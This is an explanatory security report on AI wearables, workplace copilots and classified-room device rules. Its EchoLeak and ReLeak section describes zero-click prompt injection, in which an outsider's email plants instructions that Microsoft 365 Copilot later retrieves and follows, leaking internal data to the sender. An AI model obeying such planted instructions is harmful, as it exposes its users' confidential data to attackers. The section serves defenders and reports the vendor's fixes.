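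In the summer of 2026, Meta made the capture LED on its glasses harder to defeat. One update disables the camera if someone has drilled out the light. Another, announced on 27 August, stops a recording if the wearer covers the light halfway through, as The Next Web's *Meta's glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* reports. These fixes help against secret filming of strangers, but they do little for a defence site, where a camera is just as unwelcome with its light on. European regulators have similarly objected to the lack of any lawful basis under privacy law for filming bystanders, not to the light. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at a US privacy group, remarks in EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything* that the light is small and that not everyone knows what it means.

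In September 2026 Meta announced glasses without a camera. Kashif (2026) welcomed them as a good first step in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*. They still have a microphone, for calls and for Muse, Meta's voice assistant. A site that bans only cameras would let them in, although the microphone is the larger problem in a meeting about unreleased work.

### Accidental activation

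A device that waits for a wake word will sometimes detect it when nobody has said it. If the detector checks the incoming sound ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even one error in 36,000 starts an unwanted recording every hour. The maker can require a closer match, but the device will then miss some genuine commands. Customers notice missed commands immediately but may never notice a false recording.

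The best-known measurements come from smart speakers. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun, Mandalari and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television programmes twice to speakers in the US and the UK. They tested Amazon Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant, and used cameras, network traffic and the vendors' logs to detect when each one activated. The highest rate they reported was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. Early results from the same project gave averages of 1.5 to 19 activations a day, depending on the device. The team found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly.

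At the highest rate, a one-hour meeting of 9,000 words would set off a speaker about 1.3 times. But these speakers are several generations old, and television dialogue isn't much like a planning meeting. Meta's voice notice gives no rate for its glasses. An organisation could measure one itself, because the Meta AI app keeps a log of each owner's recordings, including the false activations. Engadget warns owners that the number will probably surprise them. A few volunteers could wear the glasses to ordinary, unrestricted meetings for a week and count the unintended recordings.

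Even a low rate of accidental activation adds up across a workforce. If 50 employees wear glasses, each hears four hours of speech a day, and the glasses activate by mistake once in ten hours of speech, Meta receives 20 accidental recordings a day from that workplace. The rate is an assumption, roughly a tenth of the highest rate in the speaker study. Most of the recordings would be a few seconds of unimportant speech, but nobody controls what they capture.

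Processing speech on the device would largely solve this problem, but some vendors have moved in the other direction. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo owners keep the audio of their requests on the device. Meta withdrew its storage opt-out a month later.

### Recorders that run all day

Bee, a bracelet that Amazon acquired in 2025, transcribes the conversations around the wearer without waiting for a wake word. It deletes the audio and keeps the text, which appears in an app on the wearer's iPhone. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening* reported that the device did most of its processing in the cloud and used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as its own. At the time of the sale, eWeek could not say whether plans to move the processing onto the device would continue, so a buyer should ask Amazon where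 it happens now.

Amazon emphasises that Bee never stores audio and that only customers can access their transcripts. The first promise gives a security officer little protection because, as with Granola, the text is more useful than the audio. At 9,000 words an hour, a wearer who spends five hours a day in conversation collects 225,000 words in a working week, or a little over a megabyte. A single charge lasts up to seven days, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*, so the wearer may not take it off to charge it between Monday and Friday. Bee stops recording after 15 minutes of silence, but very few meetings contain a silence that long. It has a mute button and an indicator light, but the wearer would have to remember to press the button and colleagues would have to know what the light means.

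Plaud makes small recorders that clip to clothing or a phone. The wearer starts a recording, and the app later turns it into a transcript and a summary. Plaud's *AI Data Usage Transparency Policy* states that data stays on the user's device unless the user turns on cloud synchronisation, and that Plaud's employees have no direct access to it. Plaud also uses outside AI providers for its AI features, so a recording stored only on the device may still pass through another company's servers when the user asks for a summary.

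A shielded room delays leaks from wearable devices that store data, but does not prevent them. A person wearing Meta's glasses cannot ask the assistant anything in a room that blocks radio signals, but the glasses can still store photos until the wearer imports them. A clip-on recorder with its own memory works normally there and can transfer the file to the phone afterwards.

### What running routes gave away in 2018

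Wearables can leak sensitive information even when they are kept out of secret rooms, as the US military learned from a fitness app. In November 2017 Strava, which runners and cyclists use to record their routes, published a world map of its users' combined activity. The map named nobody, but in January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed military bases. Few local people in parts of Afghanistan and Syria used the app, so the bright lines there mostly showed soldiers jogging around the inside of a perimeter or moving along supply routes.

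The soldiers had recorded their runs outdoors, where rules about classified rooms did not apply. No single run was secret, and the damage came from combining thousands of harmless records. On 3 August 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, prohibited personnel from using location features on personal or government-issued devices, apps and services in designated operational areas. Elsewhere, commanders were to weigh the risk themselves. Air Force Times quotes a Pentagon statement that the market for such devices "presents a significant risk" to personnel on and off duty.

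Shanahan banned only the location features of fitness trackers, and only in certain places, so a soldier could keep the watch and switch those features off. This works when the owner can find the switch and it stays off. AI glasses are a harder case because Meta removed the switch that let US owners turn off voice storage.

Wearable assistants collect the same kind of data, along with what people say. According to ConsumerAffairs, Bee's daily summaries cover the wearer's locations as well as conversations and tasks. Strava published its map, whereas Amazon says it keeps Bee's transcripts private, so an outsider would need access to the customer's account, a breach or a court order to read them. But someone who obtained a few engineers' summaries would learn where they had been and what they had discussed there.

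### The Air Force rule of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US Air Force updated its instruction on dress and personal appearance to forbid "smart glasses with photo, video or artificial intelligence capabilities while in uniform", as quoted in The Independent's *Air Force bans airmen from using smart glasses*. According to ClearanceJobs, the instruction also applies to the Space Force. A spokesperson said the reason was operational security, which means keeping adversaries from learning small facts they could use to work out plans.

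Since this is a dress rule, it applies to an airman in uniform at a supermarket but not to a civilian mechanic beside a fighter jet. The 104th Fighter Wing, an Air National Guard unit at Barnes in Massachusetts, has a broader ban at its own base. Thayer (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses*, announced that the wing's commander, Colonel Michael Glass, had extended the ban to civilian staff and to military members out of uniform. ClearanceJobs reports that the extension covers the Air Force's whole civilian workforce, but Glass commands only the wing.

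Dana Thayer, who is in charge of information protection there, is mainly concerned with areas outside secure rooms, since the base already prohibits most personal devices inside them. Glasses could record conversations, building layouts, guards' check-in procedures and controlled unclassified information, then send it all to servers not approved for such material. He told Task & Purpose, in *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform*, that he also worries about guards who check identity cards and medical staff who handle health records. Another reason was the wing's conversion to the F-35, a stealth fighter with sensitive components, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force bans Meta AI glasses over OPSEC concerns*.

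Meta's documentation contradicts Thayer's further claim that constant audio and video capture is a "core feature" of AI glasses, which DefenseScoop repeats in saying that such devices record all the time while worn. The microphone listens for the wake word, but the wearer has to press a button or speak a command to use the camera, and has to start a live AI session before the glasses listen continuously. The wearer also has to start any autocapture session, in which Meta's AI chooses what to photograph or film. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* recommends sessions of 15 to 30 minutes and a full charge for longer ones, which suggests that glasses filming continuously would run out of power well before the end of a shift.

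As evidence, Thayer mentions the common experience of talking about a product and then seeing an advertisement for it. But advertisers can also guess what people want from their searches, their location and what their friends buy. A maker's own documents are better evidence, though they are not independent proof either.

The correction matters because staff who own the glasses know they do not film all day, and may dismiss the rest of the warning. The rule is justified without that claim, because wearers can send a picture to Meta without any visible signal, the glasses sometimes activate by mistake, and Meta has no approval to hold controlled information. The Bee bracelet does record all day, but the Air Force's sentence on smart glasses does not mention bracelets.

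Thayer's description could become accurate later, though Meta's plans may change. Meta has tested "super-sensing" glasses that collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, according to the Financial Times, and executives have discussed leaving the light off. Under one proposal, Meta would upload data extracted from the footage for its AI to search, but would not store the raw footage. MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) adds that the company might bring the features to existing glasses through a software update.

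### Other services, the Army's tests and the courts

The other US services have no explicit ban, and the Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop whether it was considering a force-wide ban. New York's courts have gone further than any of them, though for a different purpose.

| | Rule | Who it binds or who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force and Space Force | No smart glasses with photo, video or AI functions | Everyone in uniform; some commanders go further |
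| Army | No ban if the glasses meet uniform and device rules | Local commanders can adjust the rules |
| Navy | No Bluetooth, headsets or hands-free devices in uniform without official need | Commanding officers |
| Marine Corps | General rule on any device that stores, records or transmits data | Commanders can prohibit devices that pose too much risk |
| New York state courts | No glasses or headwear that can record audio or video | Everyone who enters, including staff and lawyers |

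The Army is using the same glasses in its own work. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told soldiers in January 2026 that the service wanted to record 1,000 hours of vehicle maintenance through Meta glasses and train an AI system that could guide any soldier through a repair. He admitted it might not work. The Army had spent a billion dollars on an earlier device, which he called heavy and "a catastrophe". In 2025 the Army also brought Meta's technical team into its ordnance training building at Fort Lee, Virginia, where the team wore Meta's research glasses to record maintenance work and the layout of the workspace.

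Thayer feared that the glasses would capture the layout of buildings at Barnes, among other things. His concern and the Army's tests can both be sensible. At Fort Lee the Army chose the building, the task and the company that would receive the recordings, and a training workshop for ordinary vehicles holds fewer secrets than an F-35 hangar. An airman who wears personal glasses at work makes the same choices for the Air Force without the authority to make them. But whether the Army's tests are much safer than personal use depends on the terms on which Meta holds the recordings, which neither Task & Purpose nor DefenseScoop reports.

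New York's ban took effect on 20 July 2026 and covers all 1,240 courts in the state, including town and village courts (Moon, 2026, *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses*). It aims to stop people from secretly recording what happens there (Constantin, 2026, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*). Anyone who arrives in recording eyewear must hand it to a court officer, even if it has prescription lenses. This is fair, but a person who cannot see without the glasses needs to know in advance to bring another pair. Schools and theatres have since adopted bans too (Parvez, 2026, *Some places have already banned AI glasses*).

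China's military addressed wearables much earlier. In May 2015 the Liberation Army Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that soldiers who used wearables with internet access, location or voice-calling functions could be breaking secrecy rules. A recruit in Nanjing had tried to photograph his comrades with a smartwatch. In 2021 the military also barred Tesla cars from its compounds because of their cameras, according to press reports. In both cases the concern was what the device could record and transmit, regardless of its owner's purpose.

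### Banning by place, by person or by capability

New York's ban is based on place. This is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, because everyone has to pass the officers at the door, including visitors who have never read the policy. It also suits secrets that stay in one building. It fails where there is no door to guard, or where people who know the secret discuss it elsewhere, such as over lunch. The Pentagon's August 2018 rule was also based on place, but it covered areas as large as a theatre of war.

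The Air Force bans the glasses for anyone in uniform. A rule of this kind still applies off base, and it needs no search because a colleague or supervisor can see the glasses. It can also cover people whose work exposes them to sensitive details all day, such as guards and medics. An organisation without uniforms could apply it to everyone assigned to a particular project. Its weakness is that it leaves some people out, which was serious enough at Barnes for the commander to add them within a month. Similarly, the commander of the 108th Wing in New Jersey kept fitness trackers out of classified areas after the Air Force had begun to allow them, according to Neumann (2016) in *Fitness/Activity Trackers are Not Authorized to be Worn in Classified Areas*.

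A ban by capability applies to any device that can do certain things, such as store, record or transmit data in the Marine Corps' wording. It covers new products, such as pendants, without anyone having to add them to a list. However, it also covers every phone and most watches, so outside a secure room staff will ignore it unless the organisation says which uses it accepts. It also requires someone to find out what a device can do and to check again after updates.

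Which devices a rule covers depends on the capabilities it names. The Air Force lists photo, video and AI, so Meta's new camera-free glasses fall under its rule only because they contain an assistant. Plain Bluetooth glasses with a microphone and no assistant would fall outside that wording, although they can send sound to a phone running any assistant the owner likes. New York's test, whether the eyewear can record audio or video, is closer to the risk but covers only head-worn devices. A better test is whether the device has a microphone or a camera and can store what it captures or send it elsewhere.

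A sensitive organisation will probably need all three kinds of rule, based on capability, place and project membership. It should define banned devices by what they can do, so that the ban covers glasses, bracelets and clip-on recorders. It should specify where the ban is absolute, and provide lockers at the entrance and a notice telling visitors to bring ordinary glasses. Project members should also follow the ban in other work settings, such as a supplier's office or a working lunch. Exceptions should name a task, a place, an end date and the company that receives the data. People with hearing aids need a separate process.

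These controls don't extend to an employee's home, where an employer can usually only advise. Useful advice gives specific steps, such as turning off the follow-up microphone and cloud storage, checking the voice log, and taking work calls out of earshot of a recorder that belongs to someone else in the house.

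## Checking what a workplace copilot can read and approving it for sensitive information

Once the IT department buys licences for a workplace copilot, the assistant appears in Word, Outlook and Teams without anyone having to carry a new device into the building. Most of the data it draws on is already on the vendor's servers. A security officer has to find out which files and messages it can reach, which systems it sends them to, and whether anyone has approved those systems for that information. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the most useful example, because Microsoft documents it in detail and outside researchers have tested it repeatedly.

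### From the question to the log

Suppose an engineer asks Copilot what her team agreed about a delivery date. Before sending her question to the language model, Copilot adds passages from material she has permission to open. According to Microsoft, it finds them through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects a customer's mail, files, chats and calendars. Copilot also keeps the exchange in her chat history.

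A copilot can send the model far more text than the user typed. It may add several paragraphs of colleagues' emails and part of a meeting transcript to a ten-word question, and the engineer does not choose the passages. A rule against pasting sensitive text into AI tools does not cover this, because she pasted nothing.

Microsoft's Work IQ layer draws on a user's work data and builds up a picture of whom they work with and what they are working on. It is on by default for anyone with a paid Copilot licence, though users can switch it off. A foreign intelligence service would want the same information about a weapons engineer. An outsider would normally need her account to get it, but anyone who stole her login could get it by asking Copilot.

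Each exchange with Copilot leaves two records. According to Microsoft, the audit log records who used Copilot, when and in which application. It also lists the files and messages that Copilot opened, their sensitivity labels (tags such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to a document), and the company whose model answered. This logging needs no further setup if the organisation has auditing switched on. The log identifies prompts and answers only by number. Their text is stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. After a data spill, the two records together show what Copilot retrieved and what it told the user.

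Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault that Microsoft fixed in August 2025. It had caused the audit log to omit files Copilot had read. The site tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it or citing it, and the log listed the file. In records from before the fix, a missing entry does not prove that Copilot never opened a document.

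### What a web search gives away

Copilot's web searches go to Bing as a few words without the user's name, but those words can still reveal sensitive information. In one of Microsoft's published examples, a user asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product. The search sent to Bing contains the colleague's name, the product and the fact that there is a decision to make, even though the web can't answer the question.

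In another example, a user asks Copilot to summarise an internal strategy document and check whether another company has announced a similar approach. Copilot identifies clean energy policy as the document's main subject and searches for that company's announcements on it. The search sends the document's theme outside the organisation, though not the document itself. If the document described a method for jamming a particular radar, the search might name both the method and the radar's manufacturer.

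Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models on these Bing searches or share them with advertisers, and to treat them as the customer's confidential information. But the searches fall outside its data protection addendum, the contract that covers prompts and answers, and outside its commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU. Microsoft acts as a data controller for the searches, so it is legally responsible for them itself and does not only follow the customer's instructions. These terms are fairly good for a commercial firm, but they do not make Bing an approved service for controlled information.

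Web search is on by default for commercial customers, but an administrator can turn it off for everyone, or only for questions that use work data. Users can see the exact searches in the chat for 24 hours, and administrators can look them up in the logs, so a pilot group could review a few weeks of real searches before anyone decides whether to leave web search on. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Extends Its Ability to Control Copilot Processing* describes a finer control, which blocks the search only when a prompt contains a recognised type of sensitive information. Such rules work well on card numbers, but they recognise a project name only if someone has added it to a list, and a list of secret project names is itself sensitive, so switching web search off is simpler.

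### Files that nobody used to find

Copilot only shows people what they already have permission to open, but in most organisations that is far more than anyone intended. For example, a manager who cannot get a link to work for one colleague might share the folder with the whole company, and nobody reverses it. Five years later, the folder holds bid prices or a list of the people assigned to a classified programme. Few employees would find it with an ordinary search, because they would need to guess the right words and then open the file. With Copilot, they can ask a plain question, and it finds passages with a related meaning and puts the relevant sentence in the answer.

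Access controls raise no alarm in this case because Copilot has not broken any access rule. Tony Redmond, who has long written about Microsoft's office software, called the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch staggering in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026). *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns about exposing confidential data. The survey was by CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, and it measured concern rather than actual leaks.

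Even when permissions are correct, a copilot can combine harmless files into something sensitive, much as Strava's map combined harmless runs. Travel bookings, parts orders and a shared calendar might together reveal when and where a test will take place. Before copilots, a person had to compile this information. US classification rules already recognise that a compilation can be classified when its parts are not.

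An organisation can test for both problems with little effort by setting up an account with a new employee's permissions and asking Copilot for things that person should not find, such as salaries, passwords, a bid price or the names of people on a restricted project. If Copilot returns any of these, the organisation has found a file to fix. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

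### EchoLeak and the flaws that followed

All this assumes that the person asking is an employee. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit an employee's access by sending one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. The email contained instructions for the assistant, and the recipient did not have to open it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as background, the model could follow the instructions and pass internal data to the sender. This type of attack, called prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its instructions and source material as one stream of text.

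*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's full repair to May 2025, about four months after the report. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real target. GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), supports this timeline, showing that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June, the day the researchers went public. During those months customers could not have known about the weakness, and their permission settings did not protect them, because Copilot was acting for a legitimate user.

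After the repair, Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, disclosed three more flaws of the same kind on 3 December 2026, as Simonovich (2026) explains in *ReLeak*. Again the attacker only had to send an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates the repairs to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and reports no known attacks. It also notes that a block on outgoing traffic that Microsoft had documented failed. Cato sells security products and benefits from the attention, but Microsoft patched all three flaws.

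Administrators can now remove the attacker's way in by stopping Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted email. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes the setting, which is in preview and off by default. A sales team would probably lose too much if Copilot ignored its customers' messages. The setting looks much more worthwhile for staff on a protected project, since an outsider's email is the one part of their mailbox that an attacker can write.

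### Confidential mail that Copilot summarised anyway

Many organisations rely on sensitivity labels to keep certain documents away from Copilot. A data loss prevention policy, a rule that blocks particular uses of particular data, is meant to make Copilot skip anything with the label. On 21 January 2026 customers reported that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails despite such policies.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, 20 days after the first reports. The advisory does not establish how long the fault had existed before those reports. The site remarked that testing Sent Items should have been easy, since confidential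 messages naturally end up there.

In *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is fair, because the emails were the user's own, but the policy was meant to keep the text away from the AI model and failed to do so. A contractor may have applied the label because its contract limits which systems can process the text, and the author's right to read the email doesn't satisfy that limit.

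The site tested Copilot by sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking about the project. The fix had already reached the site's tenant, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose it. An organisation that repeated this test every month, with a planted message in each folder and not only the inbox, would learn of a similar fault without waiting for Microsoft's advisory.

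### The oversight office's notice of March 2026

US government staff also have a rule written for AI. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies handle classified information and CUI. Its notice of 30 March, ISOO (2026), applies existing executive orders and regulations to AI systems. Under paragraph 7, "it is prohibited for agency personnel to input classified information or CUI" into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connects to environments without the right approval.

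The wording is unclear. Taken literally, the last condition covers environments that "meet the standards for protection of CUI", but ISOO must have meant environments that do not. The ambiguity of "internet-enabled" matters more. Read strictly, the phrase would rule out almost every cloud copilot, including the government versions, because a company owns the servers and many staff reach them over the internet. The word "otherwise" suggests a narrower reading, in which an internet connection matters because it links the system to unapproved places. This seems more plausible, since the Pentagon was already offering its staff commercial models for CUI when ISOO published the notice. An agency that relies on the narrower reading should write down its reasoning.

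ISOO then describes three common types of AI system to help agencies discuss a product. An open system takes in new data and may change as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system works from controlled inputs, gives largely predictable output, and changes only when its developers or administrators change it. An asymmetric or one-way system takes in outside information but does not pass on what the user gives it.

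A consumer transcriber such as Otter fits the open type quite well, because the company trains its technology on customers' meetings. If a rival promised never to do this and updated its model once a year, its model would look closed, although every meeting would still go to the rival's servers. Paragraph 7 would prohibit its use for CUI anyway, so an official who relied only on the label "closed" would reach the wrong answer.

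A copilot in a government cloud is closest to the one-way type. It reads new mail and files all day, and the vendor promises not to train on them. With web search on, however, it also sends search queries out. Turning web search off stops this, but the copilot still reads email from outsiders, and EchoLeak showed that attackers can use an open inward channel to force open an outward one.

Even a model on an isolated network does not fit the closed type perfectly either. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so their output is not predictable in the way ISOO describes. If the operators later retrain the model on its users' conversations, it becomes open by ISOO's definition, even though nothing leaves the network. Isolation also does not stop a model trained on one project's documents from revealing them to a user cleared for another. ISOO's types describe how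 a system learns and changes, but an approving official also needs to know where the data goes and who can get it back out, for which paragraph 7 is a better guide.

### Government versions and the House of Representatives

The US House of Representatives based its decisions on where its data would go. In June 2023 its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only with information that was not sensitive. In March 2024 she banned Microsoft's Copilot from House devices because the House's cybersecurity office feared it would send House data to cloud services that the House had not approved. Microsoft was then still preparing a version for government customers. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced a Copilot pilot for House staff, with up to 6,000 licences and different terms, including stronger data protections.

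Microsoft offers Copilot in several separate clouds. The Government Community Cloud (GCC) serves public bodies and some of their contractors. GCC High is a more isolated cloud for contractors that handle controlled defence information. Chamness (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot for Defense*, reports that Copilot became generally available in GCC High in December 2025, that it runs on separate infrastructure in US data centres, and that only screened US personnel can access it.

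| | Commercial | GCC | GCC High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot available since | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Web search if nobody changes the setting | On | Off | Off |
| Anthropic's models, early 2026 | On by default for most customers outside Europe | Not available | Not available |
| Typical use | Ordinary business data | Less sensitive government contract data | CUI and export-controlled data |

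None of the three may hold classified information. Chamness, whose firm resells the service, describes GCC High as the required environment for CUI under Pentagon contracts. The standard contract clause is somewhat less strict. It requires security equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate (FedRAMP is the government's programme for assessing cloud services) and adds duties such as incident reporting. A contractor should check which of these duties the provider accepts in each cloud. Export-controlled data is a stronger reason to choose GCC High, because letting a foreign administrator see it can count as an export.

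The government versions also change after approval. Chamness expected a second wave of features in GCC High in the first half of 2026, including newer models, an agent that researches a topic across the organisation's data, and connections to other companies' software. If so, the Copilot that an officer approved in January for summarising email would be rather different from the one staff had in July.

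### Approved platforms and forbidden data

The Pentagon opened an AI service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. It gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work, including work with controlled unclassified information (CUI). Google's Gemini came first, and the Pentagon later announced plans to add ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. At the launch, some troops and officials complained about a lack of guidance and training on data security.

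DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* reports that the US military warned explosive ordnance disposal technicians, who make bombs and other munitions safe, not to upload their manuals to commercial or Pentagon-approved AI platforms. The technicians' central library describes how to take apart US and foreign weapons, and holds both controlled unclassified information (CUI) and classified material. Internal correspondence suggested that some users "may be attempting" to upload documents, although a spokesperson said there were no known cases.

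The warning matters for the library's controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the approved platforms can in principle accept. The classified part could not go on an unclassified service in any case. These manuals are restricted to qualified technicians, and a terrorist could use them to build a device that resists disposal. Brian Castner, a former bomb disposal officer, added that a foreign state would learn from them which of its weapons the US cannot take apart. Approved platforms protect information at a general level of sensitivity, but its owner may limit it to a few thousand named people. The bomb disposal community is still looking for ways to use generative AI on its technical data, under its own control.

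### Approving a copilot step by step

Approval should start with a list of everything the copilot would be able to read, including transcripts. The system needs approval for the most sensitive item on that list, even if most users only want help with travel emails. The Pentagon's cybersecurity guide for AI, DoD (2025), keeps the ordinary requirement that officials assess and authorise every system. It also recommends that they review the system's outputs, at least each time they renew the authorisation, and consider whether its data now belongs at a different level. Reviewing outputs this way is a sensible answer to the problem of compilation, in which pieces of information become more sensitive when combined.

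A contractor with classified work also needs approval to use commercial cloud services from the government office that awarded the contract. The contractor's own IT director cannot give this approval, however secure the cloud is. DCSA (2024), a letter from the agency that supervises cleared contractors, explains how the agency's staff check that a classified contract authorises these services. ISOO advises agencies to bring their information chief, security chief, CUI manager, classification staff and technicians together to discuss the question, because each of them knows only part of the answer.

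The next step is to find out who can open the data and correct the permissions before anyone gets a licence. Chamness recommends this order and warns that many organisations discover excessive sharing only when Copilot makes it visible. The administrator lists the sites and folders that are open to everyone, asks each owner to justify the open access, and removes it where nobody replies. Labels and blocking policies come afterwards. As a useful stopgap, Microsoft also lets administrators hide a SharePoint site from Copilot, but staff with a link can still open the files. A small pilot with web search off then shows what the clean-up missed.

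Microsoft explains that a policy to delete Copilot messages after one day can take up to 16 days to work. After the first day, a job that runs every one to seven days moves the message to a second hidden folder. The message stays there for at least a day, and the next run of the job deletes it, so the longest case is 1 + 7 + 1 + 7 days. A legal hold stops the deletion. When a user deletes a chat in the app, the copy in the mailbox may remain, and when an employee leaves, messages under a retention policy stay in an inactive mailbox. Administrators in GCC High were due to get separate retention settings for Copilot between March and May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps*.

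A government agency may have to keep these records by law, so the shortest retention period is not always the right one. The organisation should choose the period deliberately and apply it to everything Copilot stores. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, lists memories and Pages (documents that users create with Copilot) alongside prompts and answers. An organisation that deletes only the chats will leave some of the same content behind.

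The contract should also cover model training and staff access to data. Microsoft commits not to train its foundation models on customers' prompts, answers or files. In documentation that seems to date from 2024, it also stated that its staff have no standing access to Copilot data, and that Copilot does not use the human review that Microsoft applies to some other AI services. A buyer with sensitive data should get the current wording into the contract, since Microsoft can change a web page without the customer's consent. The buyer should also ask how support engineers get temporary access, who approves it and whether the customer sees a record.

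These promises protect customer data only to the extent that they cover the vendor's own suppliers. Microsoft says that the outside AI companies it uses may process customer data only to provide the contracted service, and it publishes a list of them that customers can subscribe to. Some of these companies are on by default. Microsoft's examples include Fireworks AI, which was the supplier in the Notion breach and runs open models on Microsoft's Foundry development platform. An AI lab also has to check whether any supplier on the list is a competitor.

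The terms can differ between models in the same product. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft objected to the new data retention policy Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Microsoft's statement that its product terms and data protection addendum apply now excludes Anthropic models labelled "Preview models with Data Retention". An employee who picks one of these models from a menu could therefore move a conversation outside the organisation's negotiated contract. Administrators should disable these models wherever staff handle sensitive data.

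### When the government objects to the vendor

A product can pass all these checks and still be unacceptable because of who makes it. According to Chamness, section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and bars contractors from using it on Pentagon contracts. In his summary, the ban makes no exception for a copy on an isolated network. Such a copy would send nothing to China, so the remaining worry would be what the developer had built into the model.

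The Pentagon has applied a version of this reasoning to an American company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the ruling still stood.

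The dispute is about control of the model, not a leak of data, and the outcome could still change. It already affects contractors that use commercial Copilot, because Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models for most of those customers in January 2026. A contractor should ask its contracting officer whether the designation covers that use, and turn the models off while it waits. It can then check the model supplier's name in Copilot's audit log to see whether anyone used the models on Pentagon work.

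## Deciding which personal devices may enter a classified room

Wearers usually decide alone, in a few seconds at the door, whether a wristband or a pair of glasses may enter a classified room. They therefore need a rule that is easy to apply and leads everyone to the same decision. US agencies have written two kinds. Some rules name products that must stay outside, and others list what a device must not be able to do, such as record sound. Over about twenty years, the agencies have come to rely mainly on the second kind.

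### The toy that could not record

In December 1998 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, banned the Furby, a talking robot toy. The Seattle Times' *Spy Agency Gets Ruffled Over Furby* (1999) reported on 13 January that the agency had posted a "Furby Alert" on its internal message system and kept the toy out of its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. The ban is often dated to 1999 because of this coverage, but HeinOnline's *Fur-bidden Tech* (2024) reproduces the alert with the date 10 December 1998.

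For a long time there was little evidence for the story. Snopes, a fact-checking site, could not find the NSA's Furby alert and declined to rate the story as true. In January 2024 the NSA released more than 60 pages to a member of the public under freedom of information law. According to 404 Media's *These Are the Notorious NSA Furby Documents* (2024), they include the alert, a memo on limiting the embarrassment after the press report, and a staff discussion about whether the toy was a threat. Staff discussed the Furby's ability to learn with an "artificial intelligent chip onboard".

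The Furby could not record anything. Roger Shiffman, whose company made it, said so, and Snopes found no recording device in the patent. The toy came with a fixed English vocabulary and used more of it over time, so owners thought it was learning from them.

The general rule in the alert was sound, though. It prohibited "personally owned photographic, video and audio recording equipment", a test based on what a device can do. The NSA misapplied this test to the Furby by relying on what the toy seemed to do. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, remarked that the agency could not just tell people to be smart and had to have a page in its manual about dolls with tape recorders. But the general rule already covered any doll with a recorder, so someone only had to find out whether the Furby had one.

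The NSA was ridiculed for banning a harmless toy but suffered little other harm. With AI wearables, admitting a device that looks harmless but has a microphone is a more dangerous mistake than banning a harmless one.

### The 2005 rules for intelligence facilities

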